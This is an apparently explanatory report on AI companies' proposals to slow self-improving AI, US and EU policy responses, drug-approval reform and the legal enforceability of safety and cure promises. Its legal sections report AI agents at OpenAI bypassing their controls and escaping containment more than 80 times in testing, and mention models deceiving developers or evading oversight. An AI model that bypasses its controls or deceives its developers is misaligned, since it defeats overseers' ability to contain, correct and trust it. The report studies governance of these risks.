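Some sceptics think the calls for a slowdown are publicity for a share sale. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, makes a more careful argument in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei means what he says, but thinks Amodei's concern comes second to his commercial ambitions. "He is not worried enough to delay going public," Karpf writes. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion.

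OpenAI's decision to put off its share sale makes this harder to dismiss. Anthropic went ahead with its own in November, at $83 a share. On 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its waiting period, the shares were up about 8% at $98.85 in early trading. Investors who expected the measures to hurt profits would presumably have sold. But one morning's price can have many causes, and investors may like a company that seems less likely to cause a disaster. Anthropic can reply that its warnings began long before it went public, and that its prospectus includes warnings that would put off some buyers.

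Karpf also argues that every step in Amodei's plan would benefit Anthropic. It already does much of the testing that it wants the law to require of everyone, and if all companies slow down together, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Amodei comes close to saying so when he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But a good safety rule will nearly always suit the companies that already follow it. If Anthropic waits alone, the waiting period is also a poor way to protect its lead, because the company with the best model gives up the most by not using it, and a rival with a slightly weaker one can catch up in the meantime. Under a law, rivals would have to wait with their own new models as well.

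Karpf's criticism of the evaluators is stronger. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it. An evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk may soon apply for a job at the company. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own its shares or depend on it financially. That helps prevent bribery but does less about the evaluators' lack of power, since METR can publish a warning but can't stop a training run.

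Other critics doubted that self-improvement was near enough to need a speed limit, as Scientific American reported in June. If they were right, Anthropic was offering to limit something it couldn't yet do, and would have sacrificed very little. They had reason to be suspicious of figures from inside the company, but there was also outside evidence that progress was speeding up. The length of task that AI models can reliably complete had been doubling about every seven months and was now doubling about every four. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled has since made the critics' doubt much weaker. It also makes the offer to slow down more significant, because Anthropic now has more speed to give up.

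### Why a conditional offer proves little

In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down if its rivals verifiably did so too, but a company that only wanted to win the race could say the same.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use points to describe a race. In their example, racing alone earns the most (4 points, against 3 if both hold back), and racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. A company with those preferences will always race. It can still offer to slow down if everyone else does, because it gives up nothing by offering until somebody meets the condition. Suppose instead that a company is truly afraid of where the race leads, and gives 4 points to both holding back and only 3 to racing alone. It would keep an agreement that it could verify. But it still gets 0 for stopping alone, so it too offers to slow down only if the others do.

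The offer is a weak signal because its expected cost is low. If honouring a slowdown would cost a company $100 billion and it sees a 1% chance that anyone will meet its conditions, the offer has an expected cost of $1 billion. A large company might gain more than that in goodwill. Harder conditions make the signal weaker, and Anthropic's were very hard to meet.

People who think the danger is extreme reject the condition. In late November, bloggers argued about whether Anthropic and OpenAI should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Häggström is in favour, because he thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. Amodei argues instead for what he calls the "race to the top", in which a leading company that behaves responsibly puts pressure on others to copy it, for instance because recruits tell its rivals why they turned down their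 offers. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

He also concedes in a footnote that a company in second place would still have some of this influence. Mowshowitz emphasizes this concession, which is important. Anthropic would have a serious safety reason to keep up if falling behind meant losing all its influence, but if it would lose only some, part of what it protects by keeping up is its business.

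A company's later conduct could show whether it wants a slowdown or mainly wants to stay ahead. A company that wants a slowdown should try to make its own conditions for one easier to meet, by funding research on how to verify a pause and by giving evaluators a contract that it can't cancel when it dislikes their findings. It should also lobby for a specific bill that includes the 60-to-90-day wait and the agency's power to lengthen it. A company that mainly wants to stay ahead would support such a law in general but object to each draft. It would also treat 14 days as enough, whereas Amodei calls it "a first small step".

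Anthropic's willingness to slow down may be tested within weeks. It plans to begin pretraining its next model in January. If OpenAI or Google releases a clearly better model before then, Anthropic will have to choose between keeping its delay and protecting its revenue.

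## How governments have responded

After its first step, Amodei's plan for slowing down depends on governments. The United States has more power over the frontier companies than any other country, and its president dismissed the idea within a day.

### The White House's case for speed

On 13 September, reporters asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down or face more regulation. He said America was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. He blamed "very negative forces" for raising dangers that he said wouldn't happen. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to The New Daily's *Trump* (2026). By 19 September he was calling the fears a hoax. *Trump announces creation of 'AI Force'* (Earle, 2026)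 quotes his promise not to "hinder or stifle" the industry. The new AI Force would look for wrongdoing through the existing criminal justice system.

Trump's main reason for opposing an AI slowdown was rivalry with China. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) also attributes his position to that rivalry and to his preference for minimal regulation. AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) reports that he wants AI to boost the American economy.

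On 29 September, after Trump had lunch with the leaders of the AI companies, a reporter asked him what a bad actor could do with the technology. Trump began his answer with medical benefits, saying that "a good actor can do tremendous in terms of medical" and praising "medical solutions that are incredible", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026). A listener could easily take this as a reason not to worry about the danger, though Trump only promised benefits and didn't say that people would die if AI development slowed down.

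When Trump argued directly for speed that day, he again cited China. He said the race would have a winner and a loser and no "second place".

Trump signed an executive order in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, but the order never mentions disease, medicine or health. It created the Genesis Mission, in which the Department of Energy is to combine federal supercomputers, scientific data and AI agents on one platform. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), justifies the effort by "a race for global technology dominance" and compares its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. It lists biotechnology among six priority fields, along with semiconductors and nuclear energy. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) likewise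 emphasises technological leadership, competitiveness and more productive research.

The order might still do more for patients than a speech about cures, because it tells officials to digitise federal research data and find out which laboratories could let AI direct experiments with robots. Javorsky and Kimmel both think biology lacks good measurements, and this work could help supply them. The benefit to medicine depends on which problems the department chooses, since the order asks for at least 20 across all the fields. In the order, Trump also calls for "dramatic acceleration in AI development", but the platform he describes is for applying AI to science, not for building AI that designs its successor.

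### An accord without a speed limit

At the September meeting, Trump signed a voluntary accord with Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company promised to set up strong internal controls, have an independent auditor check them and create a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps.

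According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment and stop it from hacking other systems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it.

Supporters can argue that outsiders don't understand these models well enough to write good rules for them, and that a law might soon be out of date. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that new technology had already "rendered obsolete" the proposals of a House task force on AI. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves questions open. The accord states that it may later make sense to turn the steps into law.

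Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Critics doubt that companies can police themselves while racing each other. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and a change to the race itself.

That summary is harsh, because an independent auditor might find serious problems. Still, audits and board committees don't limit how fast a company may improve its models. Amodei had asked for such limits two weeks earlier, but at the White House he said only that the risks were "very real" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

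The international part of his plan has made little progress either. According to ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026), Trump said that the US "rejects" any global attempt to regulate AI. In the week before the White House meeting, he and President Xi Jinping had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. This could help in an emergency, but it doesn't slow anyone down. Trump made clear that he didn't want to go much further while America was ahead, asking, "Why would I want to do anything?"

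### Faster approval for new drugs

Companies cite cures much more directly when they ask governments to change drug approval. The most detailed requests are in Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European approval, partly because regulators expect most drugs to fail. He fears that AI will produce so many promising drugs that they will "jam or overload" the system.

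Suppose a regulator can review 50 drugs a year and AI raises the number of applications from 50 to 100 a year. The backlog would grow by 50 drugs a year, so after four years a new application would wait four years for review. Speeding up AI would lengthen the queue without getting more drugs to patients, unless officials could identify the best ones early.

Amodei wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI in place of some slow and expensive steps:

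- AI models could predict how the body absorbs a drug and how the drug acts on the body.
- Predictions of toxicity could replace some of the tests on several species of animal.
- AI could choose the dose more accurately, so that trials needn't test as many doses.
- A "synthetic control arm" could use data on comparable patients, so that researchers recruit fewer people who don't receive the drug.
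- AI could help to validate early signs that a treatment works, which matters most for ageing and for diseases such as Alzheimer's.

The synthetic control arm partly answers Javorsky's objection that AI can't create more patients to test drugs on. If a trial normally needs 600 people in two equal groups, researchers might have to recruit only the 300 who take the drug. But people who join trials are often healthier than the patients in hospital records they would be compared with, so a useless drug could look effective. Regulators would have to check the method against ordinary trials before relying on it.

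This part of Amodei's request is quite cautious, because he asks regulators to prepare for these methods and adopt them once they work. He goes further by asking for "more radical and flexible mechanisms" of accelerated approval. He expects many treatments to work very well "out of the blue" and doesn't want regulators to respond with "excessive skepticism". That request depends much more on his forecast, because scepticism will still be appropriate if AI produces only slightly better drugs.

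Zuckerberg makes a similar but much vaguer request in his manifesto. According to Transformer, he wants the US government to simplify drug testing and approval, at the FDA and elsewhere, so that new cures arrive sooner.

Teslo also wants faster progress, but she disagrees with Amodei about early trials. According to Transformer, she wants more of them, starting sooner, while he wants them to have fewer requirements. Her approach would produce more human data, which AI needs in order to learn biology. His would save time on each drug only if the AI predictions are good, which researchers can't find out without human data. Regulators could do both by allowing more small trials now and dropping particular requirements as AI methods prove reliable.

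None of these reforms requires faster self-improvement, since shorter trials and reviews save the same time whether a person or an AI designed the drug. A government could therefore adopt everything on Amodei's list and still slow down frontier AI. Anthropic would profit from some of the reforms, since it sells Claude to drug companies, which might use it wherever AI is allowed to replace a test. But patients would benefit too if the reforms worked.

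### What the companies want for AI itself

For medicine and other fields that use AI, Amodei worries more about regulation slowing progress than about it missing important risks. For AI itself, he says it is time for "more serious and binding regulation". So in this essay he uses the hope of cures to ask for lighter rules on drugs, not on AI.

Anthropic's proposal would require a qualified third party to test every model above a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could accelerate the other three risks. The government could block the release of any model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei adds that the power to block releases must be limited to those four risks, with safeguards against political favouritism.

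The proposal treats automated research as a danger in its own right, which few companies have asked a government to do. But the power to block a release comes too late to stop self-improvement, because a company could spend months using an unreleased model to build its successor before the government could intervene. Amodei's later proposal for a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would help close this gap because it would cover research inside the company.

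In March 2025 OpenAI urged the White House to protect AI companies from a patchwork of state laws, and emphasised competition with China. By September 2026 Altman welcomed federal safety standards. Meta has been the least willing of the three to accept new rules. Zuckerberg opposes policies that delay American releases, and in his manifesto he cites the promise of cures to argue for faster drug approval and, more mildly, against limits on what AI models can do in biology.

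The industry also spends money on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that supports candidates who favour light regulation, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including Brockman and Andreessen's investment firm. Andreessen had called preventing life-saving AI a form of murder, but the group's opening message emphasised innovation and staying ahead of China. Anthropic instead gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. In June, Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals on model testing and job losses.

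As Anthropic prepared to talk to lawmakers about recursive self-improvement, Jack Clark said that the coming acceleration was especially promising for science and medicine but required planning, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*. The company wanted lawmakers to understand the subject before they heard about it from others. Clark also warned that society needs tools to check whether such systems do what people intend, and he wasn't asking lawmakers to leave the process alone, though a critic could call this lobbying with a medical promise.

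### Rules that reach self-improvement

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals with self-improvement most directly. It covers four serious risks, including loss of control, which it defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Its list of possible causes includes self-improvement and AI that creates or improves other AI on its own. A company that signs the code must assess these risks and may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

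The company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable, though it has to explain them to EU regulators. Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and 3% of that would be about $1 billion.

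However, the AI Act largely exempts research and development done before a company puts a model on the European market, so it might not cover a model that a company kept entirely to itself and used to build the next one. The Act also exempts models made solely for scientific research. A specialised tool for finding drugs could qualify, but a general model also sold as a chatbot could not. European law can therefore restrict the most powerful general models without restricting scientific tools.

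California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers what companies do with models before release, though it doesn't mention automated AI research. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will get around human oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of internal use. They must report certain incidents within 15 days, such as a loss of control that injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

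SB 53 lets each company decide how much risk to accept and how fast to develop AI. A company that publishes a weak plan and follows it could comply with the law while automating nearly all its research. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, enough to pay for about ten minutes of OpenAI's computing in 2026.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The act gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up a state office to oversee them, but it doesn't limit how fast they may automate their research either. Anthropic supported both laws and a transparency law in Illinois.

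The bill in Congress closest to this subject is the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced in August. It would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation track how well AI can develop further AI. Whitesides's office describes the bill as a response to Pacing the Frontier, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development.

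It would also change the tests that the government runs on models before release. PolicyRisk (2026) explains that a developer who wanted such a test would have to agree to disclose three things on request:

- any measure it already keeps of how AI helped to build the model
- an estimate of how much of that work happened without human review
- how it made the estimate

A discussion draft from the House of Representatives (2026) would require the test to examine whether the model can do AI research on its own.

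These numbers would be useful because the best public figures on automation come from the companies, which choose their own definitions. A government that collected them from several companies could start to compare them. Pat Harrigan says in his office's press release, *Congressman Pat Harrigan Co-Leads Bipartisan Bill to Track Self-Improving AI* (2026), that "we need a clear picture of what the most advanced systems can actually do".

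But the government could easily get incomplete information. MeriTalk reports that taking part in the tests would remain voluntary and that the bill would create no new mandates for companies. A company could therefore skip the tests to avoid disclosing its figures. Companies that took part would have to share only measures they already keep, so they could avoid some disclosure by not measuring. The tests would also take place before release, when the model might already have spent months working on its successor. The government could learn from the tests that self-improvement was speeding up, but the bill wouldn't give anyone the authority to slow it down.

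Other proposals in Congress are weaker. In June, Representative Brad Sherman offered an amendment about AI that might preserve or copy itself or set its own goals. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (House of Representatives, 2026) only expresses the opinion that the government should work with companies on research to control such abilities. Senator Jim Banks has urged federal agencies to use voluntary testing to evaluate AI that can improve itself without human oversight, according to Leodex's *Senator Banks urges Trump administration to evaluate autonomous AI systems*.

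| Rule | Force | On AI that builds AI | On use inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, alongside a binding law | Names it as a possible cause of losing control | Signatories may go on using a model only if they judge the risks acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Doesn't name it | Companies must plan for the risks and report their assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | Sets no limit on its pace | Similar approach to California's |
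| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Bill, with voluntary tests | Tests for it and asks how much AI helped to build the model | Would disclose some past use, but not restrict it |

Promised cures have almost no formal role in these rules. California's legislators mention medical advances in the introduction to SB 53 as a possible benefit of AI, but a company can't use them to avoid its duties under the law. Under the European code, a company could try to argue that large medical benefits make a larger risk acceptable, but the code doesn't specify how much weight regulators should give such a promise. The congressional bill would only gather information. A promise of cures is therefore more likely to influence whether legislators pass a rule than how officials apply it.

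Drug regulators routinely weigh benefits against risks. They approve chemotherapy that makes patients very ill, because trials have shown that it can save their lives. If AI regulators did the same, a company could use promised cures to justify a dangerous model, but it would first need evidence that this model would help produce them. It would also have to show that a safer or more specialised model couldn't.

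## Whether the promises can be enforced in law

A company that promises to cure cancer within ten years and fails hasn't broken a contract, but it may still have legal duties to its shareholders, to a charity that controls it, to investors who heard the promise, or to the public. American law treats these duties separately and enforces some promises much more readily than others.

### The duty to consider the public

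The directors of Anthropic and OpenAI must weigh the public benefit in their company's charter against profit. Under Delaware law, these directors owe no duty to people merely because they stand to benefit, so a patient can't sue them for neglecting the public benefit. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue over the balance. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, they need only own $2 million worth of shares when that is less than 2%.

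Anthropic's listing in November made this much easier. When private investors valued the company at $965 billion, 2% of its shares cost about $19 billion. At the price on 30 November, about 20,000 shares are enough, and a pension fund could easily own that many.

Such a fund would still probably lose. A court will accept the directors' decision if they were well informed, had no conflict of interest and reached a conclusion that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. Suppose the fund argued that Anthropic should move $1 billion from training models to Alzheimer's trials. The directors could answer that better models will do more for Alzheimer's patients, and a reasonable person could believe that. The directors could defend the six-week delay of the next model equally well if a shareholder objected to it.

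So the duty mostly gives directors freedom. Ortutay reports that Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated this with Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much money that, in Gadinis's view, Twitter's directors had to sell even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered their doubts about him. Similarly, Anthropic's directors can slow its research for the public's sake with little risk that shareholders will win a lawsuit over the lost profit. A public benefit corporation therefore can't credibly claim that the law forces it to race.

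Delaware also requires these companies to report to shareholders at least every two years on how they have promoted their public benefit. But the board chooses the objectives and standards, and experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is helping society. A board could adopt a medical measure, such as the number of new treatments its models have helped bring into human trials, and outsiders could then use it to check the promise of cures. No law requires a board to adopt such a measure.

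Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to hold the company to its mission. The trust elects three of the seven directors and nominates a fourth, who could break a tie. But the fourth director needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. Gadinis points out that the trustees can't make everyday decisions either. If they thought the company was moving too fast, they would have to remove directors, and they might not be able to remove a majority.

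### OpenAI's obligations as a charity

OpenAI began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise what charities do with their assets. OpenAI therefore needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, to accept its restructuring in October 2025. They agreed not to oppose it, and OpenAI accepted conditions that include these:

- The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove the directors of the for-profit company.
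- On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the company's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

The condition on safety decisions is stricter than Delaware's ordinary rules, which let directors weigh a danger to the public against profit. A director who wanted to go ahead with a risky training run couldn't use revenue to justify it, but could still argue that it might help cure cancer, since a cure would serve OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. By excluding profit, the condition may have made promised cures a more useful argument among OpenAI's directors.

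The committee's power over releases also comes too late to do much about self-improvement. The main conditions concern governance and safety rather than spending on medicine. The Foundation's $25 billion commitment came with no deadline, so an attorney general would find it hard to prove the Foundation had broken it.

Members of the public generally can't enforce a charity's purpose in court, but they can complain to the attorney general, as the campaign group EyesOnOpenAI has done. ArcaMax reports that the group wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calling OpenAI leaders' shares in Cerebras, a chip company that does business with OpenAI, "evidence of self-dealing".

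Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money in its early years, did get to court, where he argued that its leaders had betrayed its founding purpose as a charity. Tabios (2026) reported in May, in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, that the jury had found against him in the $150 billion case. The attorneys general weren't parties to that case, so they can still enforce their own conditions. But if a co-founder as rich as Musk couldn't hold OpenAI to its original promises, an ordinary donor is unlikely to try.

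### What investors can do about a forecast

Investors can sue over false or misleading statements that would matter to a reasonable buyer. Courts assume no reasonable buyer would rely on vague praise, which lawyers call "puffery", so a restaurant can advertise the best coffee in the world without proving it.

The law also gives opinions some protection. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a company's offering documents isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. Investors can still win if the speaker didn't believe the opinion, or if leaving out facts about its basis made it misleading. Courts would probably treat the statements that Constantin quotes from Anthropic's video and founders' letter very differently.

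| What Anthropic told investors | How a court would probably see it | What a buyer would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| AI can create "an age of miracles" | Puffery | Almost nothing would be enough |
| Major diseases will be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" | Opinion about the future | Amodei didn't believe it, or left out facts that made its basis misleading |
| Its work can cut the writing of trial reports "from months to minutes" | Claim about the present | It was false or misleading, and it mattered to investors |

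If Anthropic's biologists had told Amodei before filming that the trials alone would take 15 years, his forecast might have misled investors even if he sincerely disagreed with the biologists, because investors would assume he had received no such warning. There is no public evidence that he did. Amodei has also made similar forecasts since 2024, so it would be hard to argue that he invented this one for the sale.

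Since 1995, a federal law has also shielded listed companies from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements if the statements come with meaningful warnings, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew they were false. Congress excluded statements made in connection with an initial public offering, when a company first sells shares to the public, so the law protected Amodei least when he made his boldest forecast. Judges can still decide, under an older judge-made rule, that Anthropic's many pages of warnings made the forecast harmless.

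Investors also have less to prove when they sue over an offering than in an ordinary fraud case. A company is liable for a material false statement in its registration statement even if it made an honest mistake. The founders' letter first appeared with Anthropic's original filing, according to Constantin, so its claims probably fall under this strict rule. The sales video is covered by a different rule, under which Anthropic could defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care.

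The deadline for suing is a bigger obstacle. Investors must generally sue within three years of the offering, or within five years of the statement if they allege fraud. For Anthropic, those limits fall in November 2029 and November 2031. Amodei's forecast runs until November 2036, so investors would lose the right to sue at least five years before they could know that the diseases hadn't disappeared. To sue in time, they would have to rely on evidence of what he knew in 2026.

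A forecast with a near date is legally riskier than one with a distant date. In early November, OpenAI's president predicted significant progress against disease within 12 to 18 months, so by about May 2028. If OpenAI repeated that prediction to investors during the share sale it plans for 2027, the investors could see whether it came true and still have time to sue. Securities law may therefore encourage executives to choose distant dates.

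For now, Anthropic's investors have no loss to recover. Someone who paid $83 a share was up almost $16 by the morning of 30 November. If the price later fell to $60, that buyer could claim at most $23 a share under the strict rule, and Anthropic could reduce that amount by showing that the fall had nothing to do with the false statement.

### What regulators have punished

American regulators have brought several cases over exaggerated claims about AI, and the best-known ones concern what a product could already do.

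- In March 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000. One of them, Delphia, had said that it used AI to analyse its clients' data when choosing investments, which it didn't do.
- In September 2024, a company called Pieces Technologies settled with the attorney general of Texas, who alleged that it had overstated the accuracy of AI software that summarised hospital patients' records.
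- In the same month, the Federal Trade Commission announced a $193,000 settlement with DoNotPay, which had sold an AI "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human one.
- In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of the shopping app Nate with fraud. They said he had raised over $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere did much of it by hand.

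These regulators could compare the claim with what the software did or what the company had tested, but nobody can make that comparison for a cancer cure due in 2036.

Anthropic's claims about self-improvement are more exposed to this kind of case than its claims about cures, because they partly describe the present. For example, its claim that Claude leads 26% of the company's model research by a stated measure is already either true or false. Anthropic's public account of its speed-up in August was more reassuring than its private one, but it wasn't false or part of a share sale. If a company gave investors a similarly reassuring figure that its own estimate contradicted, the investors would have a much stronger case than they would over a failed prediction about Alzheimer's disease.

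Regulators also demand scientific evidence from anyone who sells a product as a treatment for disease. An executive who predicts that AI will one day cure cancer isn't selling a treatment, so this requirement doesn't apply.

### The lawsuits about safety and speed

State attorneys general have used consumer law more aggressively against OpenAI. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general alleged that the company put releasing products quickly ahead of users' safety while falsely assuring them that ChatGPT was safe. Eight more states sued on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is also that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents.

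The states cite OpenAI's largely abandoned nonprofit status as part of a façade. They also cite an unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing to safety research. In 2023, OpenAI had promised to devote to that research 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. A plaintiff can compare such a promise with the company's records. OpenAI has never said what share of its computing will go to cancer research, so a plaintiff making a similar claim about cures would have no figure to check.

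Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the eight states also seek an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) lists this alongside other demands, such as changes to ChatGPT, penalties and damages. The order could have the largest effect of these demands, because OpenAI might not be able to meet the condition for years. Even its chief scientist doesn't think that alignment is solved.

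OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had added parental controls and other protections for young users. He also said that AI policy should apply "to the entire AI industry – not just one company". That is a reasonable objection to the demand about self-improvement, because an order against OpenAI alone would leave its rivals free to continue. After Florida asked a judge in September to bar new models that lacked outside oversight, Pusateri pointed to the company's pause in training, which ended on 1 October.

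#### The nonprofits' case

On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the AI division of SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The nonprofits call recursive self-improvement itself an unlawful practice, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

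EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes two court orders that the nonprofits want. One would bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best they had on the day of the lawsuit. The other would stop AI from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable systems. Anthropic says Claude leads a quarter of its model research but does none of it fully autonomously, so the company could argue that the second order would change nothing yet. The first order would stop progress at the frontier no matter how much of the work people did.

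The opening pages of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quote the executives' warnings rather than their promises of cures. The nonprofits write that the companies themselves say they are approaching the moment when AI will begin "improving itself without human intervention", and they cite the warning about insurance in Anthropic's amended prospectus. Such warnings could protect Anthropic against its shareholders, but here they help the nonprofits because they suggest that the company knew of the danger and carried on.

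The nonprofits face several legal obstacles. One is that a private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property, and a catastrophe that hasn't happened has not caused them such a loss. Irreplaceable says it had to move resources from other work to deal with AI risks. California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss in 2023, in a medical association's case against the insurer Aetna, so the requirement may not be very hard to meet.

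The court order the nonprofits want will be harder to win. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, considers their evidence of safety failures substantial, but says that proving a serious risk doesn't prove that a court may suspend a whole category of technology. In his view, they also tend to treat incomplete understanding of AI as an inability to control it. Regulators allow some medicines that people don't fully understand, because doctors can test and monitor them. The nonprofits could reply that drug companies must run those tests before they sell a drug, and that an AI system might escape its tests, which a drug can't do.

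A judge may also prefer to leave such a large decision to lawmakers. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, notes that the nonprofits sued just after Democrats, who had stressed the need to regulate AI, won back control of Congress.

A separate lawsuit makes the opposite accusation, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division illegally agreed to slow AI down, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites CBS News. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. This rule is probably one reason Amodei wanted the government's support for his plan, and it gives companies a legal argument against coordinated pacing that is unrelated to patients.

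#### California's case

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, four days after the nonprofits sued. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it kept strict control. He calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development first. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

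Bonta writes that AI is already used in medical diagnosis and drug research and has "great potential to achieve scientific breakthroughs", but can fulfil this potential only if companies develop it safely. He then cites the rapid pursuit of recursive self-improvement as a reason why oversight is essential. Companies that promise cures sometimes imply that caution would delay them, whereas Bonta treats caution as a condition for achieving them.

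He asks the court to end the alleged unlawful practices and remove the danger to the public, but not to stop self-improvement. He also seeks repayment of improper gains and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, or about four minutes of OpenAI's computing costs in 2026. If it counted a misleading assurance to each of a million Californians, they would total $5 billion.

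OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its models bypassed their controls, and said it was building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring. This may help OpenAI argue that the danger has passed, but it doesn't address the allegation that its earlier assurances were misleading.

| Case | Filed in 2026 | What the plaintiffs want for future models | Position in mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
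| Florida against OpenAI | June | No new models without outside oversight | Motion pending |
| Eight states against OpenAI | 14 October | No self-improving models unless aligned | Pending |
| Four nonprofits against five developers | 12 November | No more capable models, and no AI running the research | No ruling |
| California against OpenAI | 16 November | Safer development and testing | Newly filed |

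### Promises that bind, and arguments that don't

Promises about safety are much easier to enforce in law than promises about cures. California's SB 53 requires frontier companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish and forbids misleading statements about whether they have, as Fortune (2026) reported when a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. OpenAI's 2025 conditions give the attorneys general specific terms to enforce, and investors can hold a company to what it says about its current abilities. A company could make a promise of cures just as binding by signing a contract to devote a fixed share of its computing to medicine, with a deadline and an auditor, but no frontier company has announced such a contract.

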